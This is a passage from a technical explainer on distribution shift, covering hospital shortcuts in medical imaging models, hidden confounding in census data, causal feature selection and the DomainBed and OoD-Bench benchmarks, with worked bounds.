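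Editing the images gave more direct evidence of a shortcut. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half.

If one source has only positive cases and the other only negative ones, then by the counting argument matched features have a joint error of at least 1, the same as random guessing. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that unsupervised domain adaptation cannot work on such data, because removing the source from the features also removes the label.

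### Do current models still rely on the hospital?

The closest recent counterpart to the engineered cohorts comes from pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested six foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. They trained classifiers on the models' features for four cancer datasets, each with slides from two hospitals. They raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from zero to the maximum in five steps, keeping the number of slides fixed. The test slides had no such correlation.

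Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, and for most combinations of model and classifier it fell substantially. But the models differed widely. On breast cancer subtypes, balanced accuracy averaged over the range of correlations was 89% with features from the model CONCH and 62% with features from KAIKO. Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes each hospital's characteristic shift and scale from the features. It lowered the average score in 34 of 48 comparisons.

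*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) trained seven network architectures on each of four public chest X-ray datasets. One network trained on Spanish images had an average AUC of 0.944 on new images from the same dataset, 0.646 on images from Stanford and 0.578 on images from Boston. Another network identified the source dataset almost perfectly. These results do not show how much of the drop in AUC comes from reliance on the hospital, because patients and labels also differ between datasets, and two radiologists often disagreed with the public labels they reviewed.

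Performance does not always drop sharply at new hospitals. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a system for reading chest X-rays in Thailand whose average AUC was 0.994 at the institution that developed it and 0.970 at 13 other hospitals. Sensitivity fell more, to 67% for partial lung collapse, although that estimate rests on only 118 cases. A system can therefore still rank cases well at new hospitals even when its decision threshold no longer works well there.

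A model can also encode the hospital without relying on it. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that subtracting each hospital's average features from those of its stomach slides reduced the accuracy of a hospital classifier from 91% to 71%. A stronger correction reduced it to below 60% but did not improve diagnosis any further, so the remaining traces of the hospital were apparently irrelevant to the task. Tests like that of Carretero and colleagues are therefore better evidence of whether a model relies on the hospital than the accuracy of a hospital classifier.

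### What balancing the hospitals fixes

Giving every training hospital the same disease rate removes the correlation between hospital and label. In the balanced cohort of Zech and colleagues, the gap between performance inside and outside the training hospitals disappeared. Equal rates also reduce both lower bounds on the joint error to zero.

However, balancing by discarding images can reduce performance. The model trained on the balanced cohort had an AUC of 0.732 at Indiana, compared with 0.815 for the model trained on all the data from both hospitals. *When More is Less* (2023) examined the same trade-off across four chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. In 43% of settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered the worst-group accuracy over both hospitals. Balancing helped in some cases but not in others.

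Balancing is impossible if a hospital supplies only positive or only negative cases. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study collect both, but they say this alone will not prevent shortcuts.

Equal pneumonia rates across hospitals leave several problems unsolved. One hospital may still label pneumonia more loosely than another, and a model trained on data with a 5% pneumonia rate will overestimate the risk at a hospital where the rate is 1%. Pneumonia can also be correlated with the department within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in portable X-rays from inpatient wards and 32.8% in those from the emergency department, and a network told the two groups apart without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and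 colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Evaluating each hospital separately can reveal the shortcut without data from a new hospital. The pooled AUC was 0.931, but the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Testing at a new hospital is a stricter check, but it can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model could use either as a shortcut and still pass the test.

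Treatment can also create such a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A model that detects the tube could do well on every hospital's archives yet miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients in an emergency department.

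## Records of people in different US states: causes that were not measured

A census record leaves out much of what affects a person's income, such as the local economy and language, whereas an X-ray shows a radiologist most of what matters for a diagnosis. An unrecorded cause that affects both the inputs and the label is called a *hidden confounder*. If its distribution differs between states, P(Y|X) usually differs too, even when the process that produces the label is the same everywhere.

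### A line with the wrong slope

Suppose Y = X − 3U and X = U + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and nobody has recorded U. U is always −1 in one environment and always +1 in another.

In the environment with U = −1, Y equals X + 3, and in the other it equals X − 3. The slope is +1 in both, but the expected label differs by 6 at every X, so the covariate shift assumption fails for every input. In the pooled data, X has variance 2, with 1 from the noise and 1 from U. The covariance of X and Y is 2 − 3 · 1 = −1, so the pooled regression line has a slope of −0.5, a reversal that is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

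The pooled line has the wrong slope but still predicts better on the pooled data, with a mean squared error of 4.5 compared with 9 for the line Y = X. This is because a high X suggests that U is +1 and therefore that Y is low. In a new environment where U = u, the pooled line has an error of 2.25(1 + u²) and Y = X has an error of 9u², so the pooled line is better whenever u is more than about 0.58 from zero. Even then, it can become worse if something moves X without moving U. For example, if u = 1 and X is lowered by 2, the pooled line's error is 22.5, while the error of Y = X is still 9.

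To compute the terms of the bounds, let the label be 1 if Y is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is then 1 when X > −3 in one environment and when X > 3 in the other, and the labelling disagreement term is 0.98. The joint error term λ is only 0.32 if H contains all rules based on X. The best of these rules predicts 1 when X is between −3 and 0, and 0 when X is between 0 and 3, so it too uses X as a clue to U.

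Recording U would make the labelling the same in both environments and reduce the disagreement to zero. But U never takes the same value in both, so support overlap would fail and the divergence term would be 1. A learner with data from only one environment could not estimate the effect of U.

### How often P(Y|X) changes in real records

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the accuracy a model loses between one real population and another comes from a change in P(Y|X). They used five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two concern the length of taxi rides and the severity of road accidents.

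They split each drop in accuracy with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). We can compare P(Y|X) in two populations only for inputs that occur in both, so the method constructs a shared distribution of inputs, proportional to

P_S(x) · P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x)).

This is large only where both populations have many examples. The drop then has three parts:

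1. Move from the source inputs to the shared inputs and keep the source labelling. Any change in error is due to X.
2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the target labelling. Any change in error is due to Y|X.
3. Move from the shared inputs to the target inputs and keep the target labelling. Any change is again due to X.

For the colour rule on the noisy two-bit digits, the error rises from 0.15 to 0.21, then to 0.86 and then to 0.90. The step from 0.21 to 0.86 is due to the change in Y|X and makes up 87% of the increase. With clean labels, the same rule fails just as badly, but the whole increase is due to the change in X. A rule can therefore rely on a spurious correlation even when little of the increase is due to Y|X.

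In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, each source example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that its input came from the target, and each target example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that its input came from the source. Unlike importance weights, these weights cannot become extremely large. The second step requires target labels, so the method can diagnose failures but not predict them.

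Liu and colleagues selected seven settings and applied the split to XGBoost, a model based on decision trees. They constructed the last setting in the table by changing the mix of ages within California.

| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
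| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

They also looked at 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of these pairs, Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the drop, and in 70% it accounted for more than 60%. (The paper's introduction says Y|X shift was the main cause in 80% of the pairs.) Y|X shift may be less dominant among pairs with small drops.

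Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason, and they tested this for California and Puerto Rico. They found that P(Y|X) differed most among college-educated people in fields such as business and education, where communication matters. The income data did not include how well people speak English, so they added that variable from the original survey. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable did not significantly improve accuracy when the target was South Dakota, so it helps only if it is the missing cause that differs between the two places.

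Training methods designed for robustness did not help consistently. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets and 45 methods. It again found that shifts in Y|X were the most common kind, and that robust algorithms did no better than ordinary ones.

### Causal features against all features

If conditional shift is so common, one might restrict a model to features whose relation to the label should be stable, usually the causes of the label. When all direct causes are known and a shift changes only the inputs, the probability of the label given its causes stays the same. A predictor based on this probability then has the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes to the inputs.

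Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this strategy on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from a collection of datasets with natural shifts, introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). For each task, they consulted earlier research and sorted the features into groups. The examples here are for predicting diabetes:

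- **Causal:** The feature almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue. Examples are education and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal:** This group includes the causal features and adds those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also increase weight.
- **Anti-causal:** The label almost certainly affects the feature, as diabetes affects blood pressure.
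- **All:** This group contains every available feature, whatever its relation to the label.

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including tree ensembles, neural networks, robust methods and causal methods such as IRM. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy inside and outside the training environments, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the causal ones in every task.

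Using only causal features lowered accuracy without making it more stable between environments. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between environments with all features than with causal features alone. It fell less with causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because the model always predicted the more common label.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them. This is the most surprising result, because on their own the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new environments.

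Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in their grouping of features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal ones, and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets did better than the full set, except in a task about whether students answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better there all left out the skill that the question tests, one of the clearest causes in the study. Algorithms that search for causes automatically usually returned none, and any features they returned never did better than the full set.

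### Objections to the comparison

Some of the causal groups are very small, with 5 of 7,491 features for deaths in hospital and 4 of 23 for income. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the majority label. Much of the gap between causal features and all features may therefore come from how little information the causal features contain. The arguably causal group is a fairer comparison, and in 15 of the 16 tasks its fall in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of all features.

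Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the causal features in this study were often not stable. They reexamined the three datasets with the largest gaps and found that many features classified as causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had the largest changes in their relation to the label. For many of the other features, this relation barely changed. They argue that either the classification of features as causal or non-causal is wrong or unmeasured confounders affect the data. In their view, the study therefore shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these data, not that stable causes generalise badly.

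That is a fair reading of the theory, and Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict it. But it is little help in choosing features, because expert knowledge of causes did not identify which features were stable.

Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which a model using only causal features can predict better than one using all features. The label is the sum of a causal feature's effect, the effect of several non-causal features multiplied by a factor s, and noise. In training, s = 1. The model with all features is better if s stays at 1, and the causal model is better if s changes to −1. If the causal feature is independent of the others, the two models have equal error at s = ½, where dropping the non-causal features adds as much error as relying on them too much. The causal model is then better only once the non-causal features' relation to the label has lost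 more than half its strength.

Nastl and Hardt give a simple reason why shifts in their data might not reach such a point. Under covariate shift with full support overlap, the rule that makes the fewest errors in one environment also makes the fewest in every other. Standard models come close to this rule when there are few features and many records.

This is compatible with the large Y|X shares found by Liu and colleagues, because the best rule stays the same under a conditional shift as long as P(Y=1|X) does not cross one half. If P(Y=1|X) falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for some group of people, accuracy in that group drops by 30 points, but no other rule would do better. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the source model's error with that of the best model trained on the target. The difference was small in five common comparisons between demographic groups and varied widely across their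 seven settings.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of models with all features to hidden confounding. Their analysis starts from the mutual information I(Y; Ŷ) between the label Y and the prediction Ŷ. With φ for the features and E for the environment,

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½ [I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] + ½ [I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

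The first term is the information that the features give about the label within an environment. I(φ; E) measures how much the features differ between environments, and I(φ; E | Y) measures how much they differ between environments among examples with the same label. I(Y; E) measures the shift in label proportions, and I(Y; E | φ) measures the conditional shift. The last term is the information in the features that is not reflected in the prediction.

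The formula follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The total information I(φ; Y) equals I(φ; Y | E) plus either the bracket that starts with I(φ; E) or the one that starts with I(Y; E). The two brackets are therefore always equal, and averaging the two expressions gives the formula.

Reddy and colleagues then argue that both brackets are zero if a hidden confounder affects the inputs and the label, and one of these also causes the other. When the inputs cause the label, they claim that I(φ; E) is at most I(φ; E | Y) and I(Y; E) is at least I(Y; E | φ). Since the brackets are equal, both must be zero. This leaves the information within environments minus the unused information, so they advise learning relations specific to each environment instead of one invariant relation.

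The claim does not hold in general. In the example with Y = X − 3U and equally many records from both environments, I(X; E) is about 0.49 bits and I(X; E | Y) is only 0.09. Both brackets equal 0.40 bits, and adding a little noise to Y hardly changes this. Conditioning on Y creates a new connection between X and the environment, as Reddy and colleagues say, but it can also remove part of the existing connection through U.

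Their practical advice can still be right. In this example, the mean of X in an environment equals U. A model that receives this mean, m, as an extra input can learn Y = X − 3m, which has no error in either environment or in a new one with U = 3. In a similar case simulated by Reddy and colleagues, ordinary regression, IRM and group DRO all gave a slope with the wrong sign, while regression with summary statistics for each environment gave the right sign. Adding a *proxy*, a variable that depends on the confounder, improved predictions further.

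However, a relation specific to one environment helps elsewhere only if the learner can tell which relation applies there. In the example, the learner can tell from the mean of X, because only U changes it. The decomposition does not guarantee that this is possible, since it describes an average over a given set of environments.

They also tested these ideas on eight TableShift datasets, using the same groups of features as Nastl and Hardt. The table gives average accuracy in new environments, with randomly chosen settings for each method.

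| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Adding the arguably causal features produces most of the gain. The remaining features add 0.3 points for the tree ensemble and slightly lower the accuracy of the neural network and group DRO. These averages support keeping features whose causal role is uncertain, but they are much weaker evidence for keeping features that are clearly not causes.

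The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is indirect. Reddy and colleagues infer confounding because all kinds of shift occur together in these datasets, but a change in the rules for food stamps, for example, would also change P(Y|X). Their estimates of conditional shift are not reliable either. Seven of the eight are around 2, but the labels are binary, so the true value cannot exceed 1 bit. Their simulation, in which the confounder is known, and the experiment with English proficiency provide better support.

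### Choosing variables for each environment

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, ask when a proxy helps and when it hurts. In their main example, the label has a measured cause C and an unmeasured cause U, and V is a proxy for U:

Y = U + C + noise, V = U − C + noise.

All causes and noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A model trained on C alone predicts Y = C. If the training environments have no shifts, a model trained on C and V predicts Y = 1.5C + 0.5V. Their formulas then give these mean squared errors:

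| Target | C alone | C and the proxy V |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 8 in U | 10 | 3.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 8 in V | 2 | 3.5 |
| U raised by 3 | 11 | 3.75 |
| V raised by 3 | 2 | 3.75 |

The proxy helps if the unmeasured cause shifts but hurts if the proxy itself shifts enough. The model without the proxy is better only if the extra noise in V has a variance above 2.

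Their method tries to recognise the kind of shift from unlabelled target data:

1. Fit one model for each candidate set of variables on the pooled training data.
2. Measure each model's error in every training environment.
3. Summarise the inputs of each environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
4. Learn a rule that selects a model from this summary.
5. In the target, compute the summary and apply the rule.

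In simulations where U changes only in its mean and V only in its noise, the two shifts change the data in different ways. The method's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. The proxy must fail in some of the training environments, or the rule for when to drop it cannot be learned.

The method cannot work if the same kind of shift can affect either U or V. Extra noise of variance 8 raises the variance of V from 3 to 11, whether it enters through U or directly, and leaves the mean of V and its covariance with C unchanged. Since all variables are normally distributed, the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. Raising U by 3 and raising V by 3 also produce identical input distributions. In each pair, it is better to keep the proxy for one target and drop it for the other, so no rule based on unlabelled inputs can be right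 for both, as with colour and shape on the digits.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) deals with a related ambiguity, in which several values of the confounder produce the same distribution of the proxy. It assumes that proxies are costly, for instance because they require an expert's opinion, and proposes collecting the most informative ones.

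Zuo and Wang's method gave only a small benefit on real census records. They predicted the logarithm of income for 1.66 million people, treating each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico as an environment. Their method had a mean squared error of 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for ordinary regression on all variables. This difference is much smaller than the variation between groups of held-out states. A more flexible model, in which every coefficient may vary with the environment's summary, had an error of 0.6134. When they replaced its learned summary with fixed statistics, the error rose to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, which differs greatly from the other states. The error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression.

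### What dropping a variable does to the bound

In the bound of Zhao and colleagues, dropping a variable can lower the labelling disagreement term but usually raises the source error. On the noisy digits, switching from colour to shape removes the disagreement but raises the source error by 0.10. The switch therefore helps only if the reliability of colour falls by more than 10 percentage points between source and target. It falls by 75 points, which appears to be a far larger shift than most of those in the tabular benchmarks.

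When a cause is unmeasured, dropping a variable can make both terms worse. In Zuo and Wang's example, raising U by 3 changes the expected label given C by 3, but changes the expected label given C and V by only 1.5, because V is a proxy for U and reflects part of the change. If V itself rises by 3, the expected label given C stays the same, while the expected label given C and V changes by 1.5. Dropping V therefore doubles the conditional shift when U changes and removes it when V itself changes. Adding English proficiency to the California data greatly reduced the conditional shift without lowering the accuracy in California.

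A few target labels can settle what unlabelled data cannot. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a learner with plenty of source data, a small labelled target sample and a list of candidate sets of variables, one of which gives the best predictor for the target. For linear regression, they prove that the number of target labels needed to exploit the best candidate grows like

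log(number of candidates) / Δ,

where Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next. This requires enough source data and a limited change in the inputs. No algorithm can reliably manage with fewer labels, up to a constant factor. Simple cross-validation may need a number that grows like 1/Δ², so halving the gap could quadruple the labels it needs instead of doubling them.

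Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the target differs greatly from the source. When the gap is too small to detect with the available labels, choosing the wrong set of variables adds little error.

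## ColoredMNIST and PACS in one benchmark: test scores and measured bounds

A few labels from the target can settle which predictor to use there. Domain generalisation allows none, so researchers have to choose the learning rate, penalty weights and stopping point using only the training environments. Many papers did not describe how these choices were made, so readers cannot tell whether the test data was used. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

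The first release of DomainBed has nine training methods and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS and Terra Incognita. PACS has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). Terra Incognita uses four of the camera-trap locations of Beery and colleagues. The other datasets are rotated digits, VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and Office-Home and DomainNet, which also have pictures in different styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the others.

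Of the seven datasets in DomainBed, only Colored MNIST has a conditional shift, meaning that the relation between image and label changes across environments. In the other six, the images change but probably not how they should be labelled, so these shifts are close to covariate shift.

### Three rules for choosing a model

For each method and each held-out environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways:

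- *Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of the images from every training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy on it, and repeats this for each training environment. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all of them.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the model that is most accurate on labelled images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard it as a valid benchmark, and they limit it to one look per setting, at the end of training.

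Every model-selection rule rests on an assumption about the target domain. For training-domain validation, "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" cites the 2010 bound of Ben-David and colleagues. But the rule uses only the source error, so it is sound only if the bound's other terms are small or nearly the same for all candidate models. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that training and test environments come from one distribution over environments.

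Repeating the whole study three times with new random choices meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of the nine methods.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
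| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD matching | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Ordinary training also exceeded the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7%, up from 84.5%) and VLCS (77.4%, up from the 75.9% of Albuquerque and colleagues' distribution-matching method). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain the higher scores. They add that the same techniques might also improve the other methods, so their result does not refute the earlier papers.

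### One failure inside an average

Ordinary training averages 52.0% on Colored MNIST with training-domain validation, which looks like guessing. The separate environments give a different picture.

| Held-out environment | Agreement of colour and label in the pooled training data | Accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images | 45% | 72.7% |
| Colour agrees in 80% | 50% | 73.2% |
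| Colour agrees in 10% | 85% | 10.0% |

In the first two rows, the training data includes the reversed environment, which cancels the correlation between colour and label. Colour is then useless for prediction, and ordinary training comes close to the 75% accuracy that shape allows. Ordinary training fails only when the reversed environment is held out for testing.

In that case all nine methods, including IRM, scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. The selection rule makes such low scores almost inevitable, because the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule on images from the training environments.

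Leave-one-domain-out has the same problem, because colour is a good predictor in both training environments. It also lowers accuracy where ordinary training had succeeded. If the two training environments have opposite correlations, a model trained on one does worse than chance on the other, so the rule selects settings with which the network learns nothing. This is probably why the accuracies of 73% fell to about 46%.

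With test-domain validation, accuracy on the reversed environment was 65.2% for IRM, 50.2% for MMD matching, 30.0% for ordinary training and 29.4% for CORAL. These differences explain why some methods appear to lead in the overall average. Without Colored MNIST, IRM is 1.8 points behind ordinary training under this rule, and MMD matching drops from half a point ahead to 0.3 points behind.

On the six datasets where labelling probably stays the same, matching made little difference to accuracy. Under training-domain validation, CORAL averages 69.8% on them, MMD matching 69.4% and ordinary training 69.5%.

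### Diversity shift and correlation shift

An average over such different datasets could hide methods that are good at one kind of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, therefore sort datasets by two quantities. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. *Diversity shift* concerns values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as the texture of a pencil sketch:

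½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values that occur in only one of them.

*Correlation shift* concerns values that occur in both but go with different labels:

½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values that occur in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift each lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is a failure of support overlap, restricted to features that should not matter. Correlation shift is closely related to the labelling disagreement term. For the pooled coloured digits, red and green are equally common in source and target, so correlation shift is 0.75, exactly the labelling disagreement for colour alone. It is also 0.75 with clean labels, so a large correlation shift does not imply a conditional shift in the raw data.

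To estimate diversity shift and correlation shift, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an image and its label came from. They then estimate the density of the network's features in each environment. Features that are almost absent from one environment count towards diversity shift, and the rest towards correlation shift. The method requires labels from the test environment.

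In versions of Colored MNIST with one training environment, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0 as the test correlation went from fully reversed to unchanged across five settings. The formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the nonzero estimates are somewhat low but in the right order.

The same check also shows how the divergence term behaves. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of inputs never exceeded 0.01 in these five versions, even when the correlation was fully reversed. It rose to 1.00 when Ye and colleagues instead coloured the test digits blue. The reversal does change the inputs, because shape and colour match less often than before. But a general-purpose distance that can detect new colours hardly registers the change when familiar colours become associated with different labels.

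### Which methods did well on which shift

Ye and colleagues classify PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals) as dominated by diversity shift. They classify Colored MNIST, NICO (animals and vehicles in different surroundings) and a modified version of CelebA (celebrity photographs) as dominated by correlation shift. They ran ordinary training and 15 other methods on all seven datasets. A method gains a point for each dataset where its accuracy is above the error bar of ordinary training and loses a point for each where it is below.

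| Method | Average, diversity shift | Score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-challenging (RSC) | 71.1% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD matching | 69.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| Ordinary training | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| CORAL | 69.5% | 0 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
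| REx | 70.0% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| DANN | 69.6% | −2 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

No method has a positive score on both kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be why so many methods look no better than ordinary training when results are averaged across all the datasets. They recommend finding out which shift is present before choosing a method.

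The scores are weaker evidence for that advice than they seem. They count wins regardless of size, so MMD matching gets +2 on diversity shift even though its average is below that of ordinary training, mainly because it loses 4.3 points on the camera traps. REx and group DRO get their +1 on correlation shift from Colored MNIST alone. For that dataset and CelebA, Ye and colleagues selected models using labels from the test environment, because high training accuracy often goes with low test accuracy under correlation shift. No method beat ordinary training by a large margin on CelebA or NICO. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

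### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, look for the reason in the small number of training environments. In their model, an image contains causal factors, such as the shape of a digit, which determine the label in the same way everywhere. It also contains factors such as colour that depend on the environment. Every causal factor must occur somewhere in the training data. They ask when a model is the best possible one in every environment, seen or unseen, and find two necessary conditions:

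- The model is the best possible one in each training environment.
- Its representation keeps all the information that the image contains about the causal factors.

The first condition is sufficient if any one of three others also holds: the representation depends only on the causal factors, which is what matching methods aim for; the training environments together cover every combination of causal and other factors; or the model remains the best one under every change to the images that leaves the causal factors intact, which is the idea behind data augmentation.

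Nobody can verify these additional conditions with only a few training environments. A method that tries to satisfy one of them can at best make success more likely, and it may violate a necessary condition. Perfect matching violates one when label proportions differ between environments, as with the pictures of cats and dogs, because the network then has to discard some of the information that distinguishes the classes. Ordinary training has no penalty that pushes the network to discard this information.

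By the same coverage condition, special methods have nothing to add when the training environments contain all the combinations. A model that is best in each environment is then best everywhere, and ordinary training optimizes for such a model directly. The clean coloured digits are such a case, apart from the difficulty of learning from few examples.

This analysis does not extend to the original Colored MNIST. In the model of Vuong and colleagues, colour gives no further information about the label once the shape is known, so covariate shift holds for the images. With the original's flipped labels, the colour rule is the most accurate one in both training environments, and the shape rule violates the first "necessary" condition. No rule is the most accurate in all three environments, so no model of the kind the theorem describes exists there.

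Vuong and colleagues report that by 2025 the older methods of matching, invariant prediction and augmentation still did not consistently outperform ordinary training when the selection was fair. They describe ensembles as the exception. These combine several models or average one network's weights from different points in its training, as SWAD does. They say ensembles beat both ordinary training and the other methods by a large margin, and suggest this is because combining models preserves more of the causal information. Their own method, which aligns features within subspaces to avoid losing that information, did better than its competitors in all of their experiments.

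### Conditional shift without a common input

None of these scores separates the error that comes from changed inputs from the error that comes from changed labelling. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) give a bound with a term for each, and cite DomainBed's result as a reason to improve the theory.

They begin with a flaw in the labelling disagreement term of Zhao and colleagues, already visible in the two separate intervals. The term compares f_S(x) with f_T(x) at the same input, so it has no unique value where source and target do not overlap. When digit colour always matches the label in the source, nine tenths of the target images have no counterpart there, and the average of |f_S − f_T| over the target can be anything from 0 to 0.9. The average over the source is still well defined, because both kinds of source image also occur in the target.

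Chen and Xia therefore compare each source input with a nearby target input. To decide which inputs belong together, they use *optimal transport*, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance. A plan γ states how much probability moves from each source input to each target input, and the best plan has the lowest average distance. They add a small penalty:

S_cov = minimum over γ of { average distance between x_S and x_T + β · H(γ) }

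H(γ) measures how far the plan departs from pairing inputs at random. It is never negative, and β is a small positive number. S_cov is their measure of covariate shift. The conditional shift is then an average over the best plan γ\*:

S_cpt = average over γ\* of the distance between P_S(Y|x_S) and P_T(Y|x_T)

For labels of 0 and 1, this distance is |P_S(Y=1|x_S) − P_T(Y=1|x_T)|. It uses the source labelling only at source inputs and the target labelling only at target inputs, so it is defined even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap.

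The penalty is needed to make the answer unique. In the two-interval example, every source input lies between −1 and 0 and every target input between 1 and 2, so every plan has the same average distance, 2. Without the penalty, the plan that corresponds to the harmful map would make S_cpt equal to 1, and the plan that corresponds to the flipped map would make it 0. With any positive β, random pairing is the only best plan, and S_cpt is ½. This value comes from the penalty, because the two input distributions don't determine which points correspond.

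### The bound and what it gives for two bits

For every model h, the bound is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt

L_h is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L and L′ are the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the label and in the output. If the loss is the absolute difference between label and output, both are 1. The proof takes three steps:

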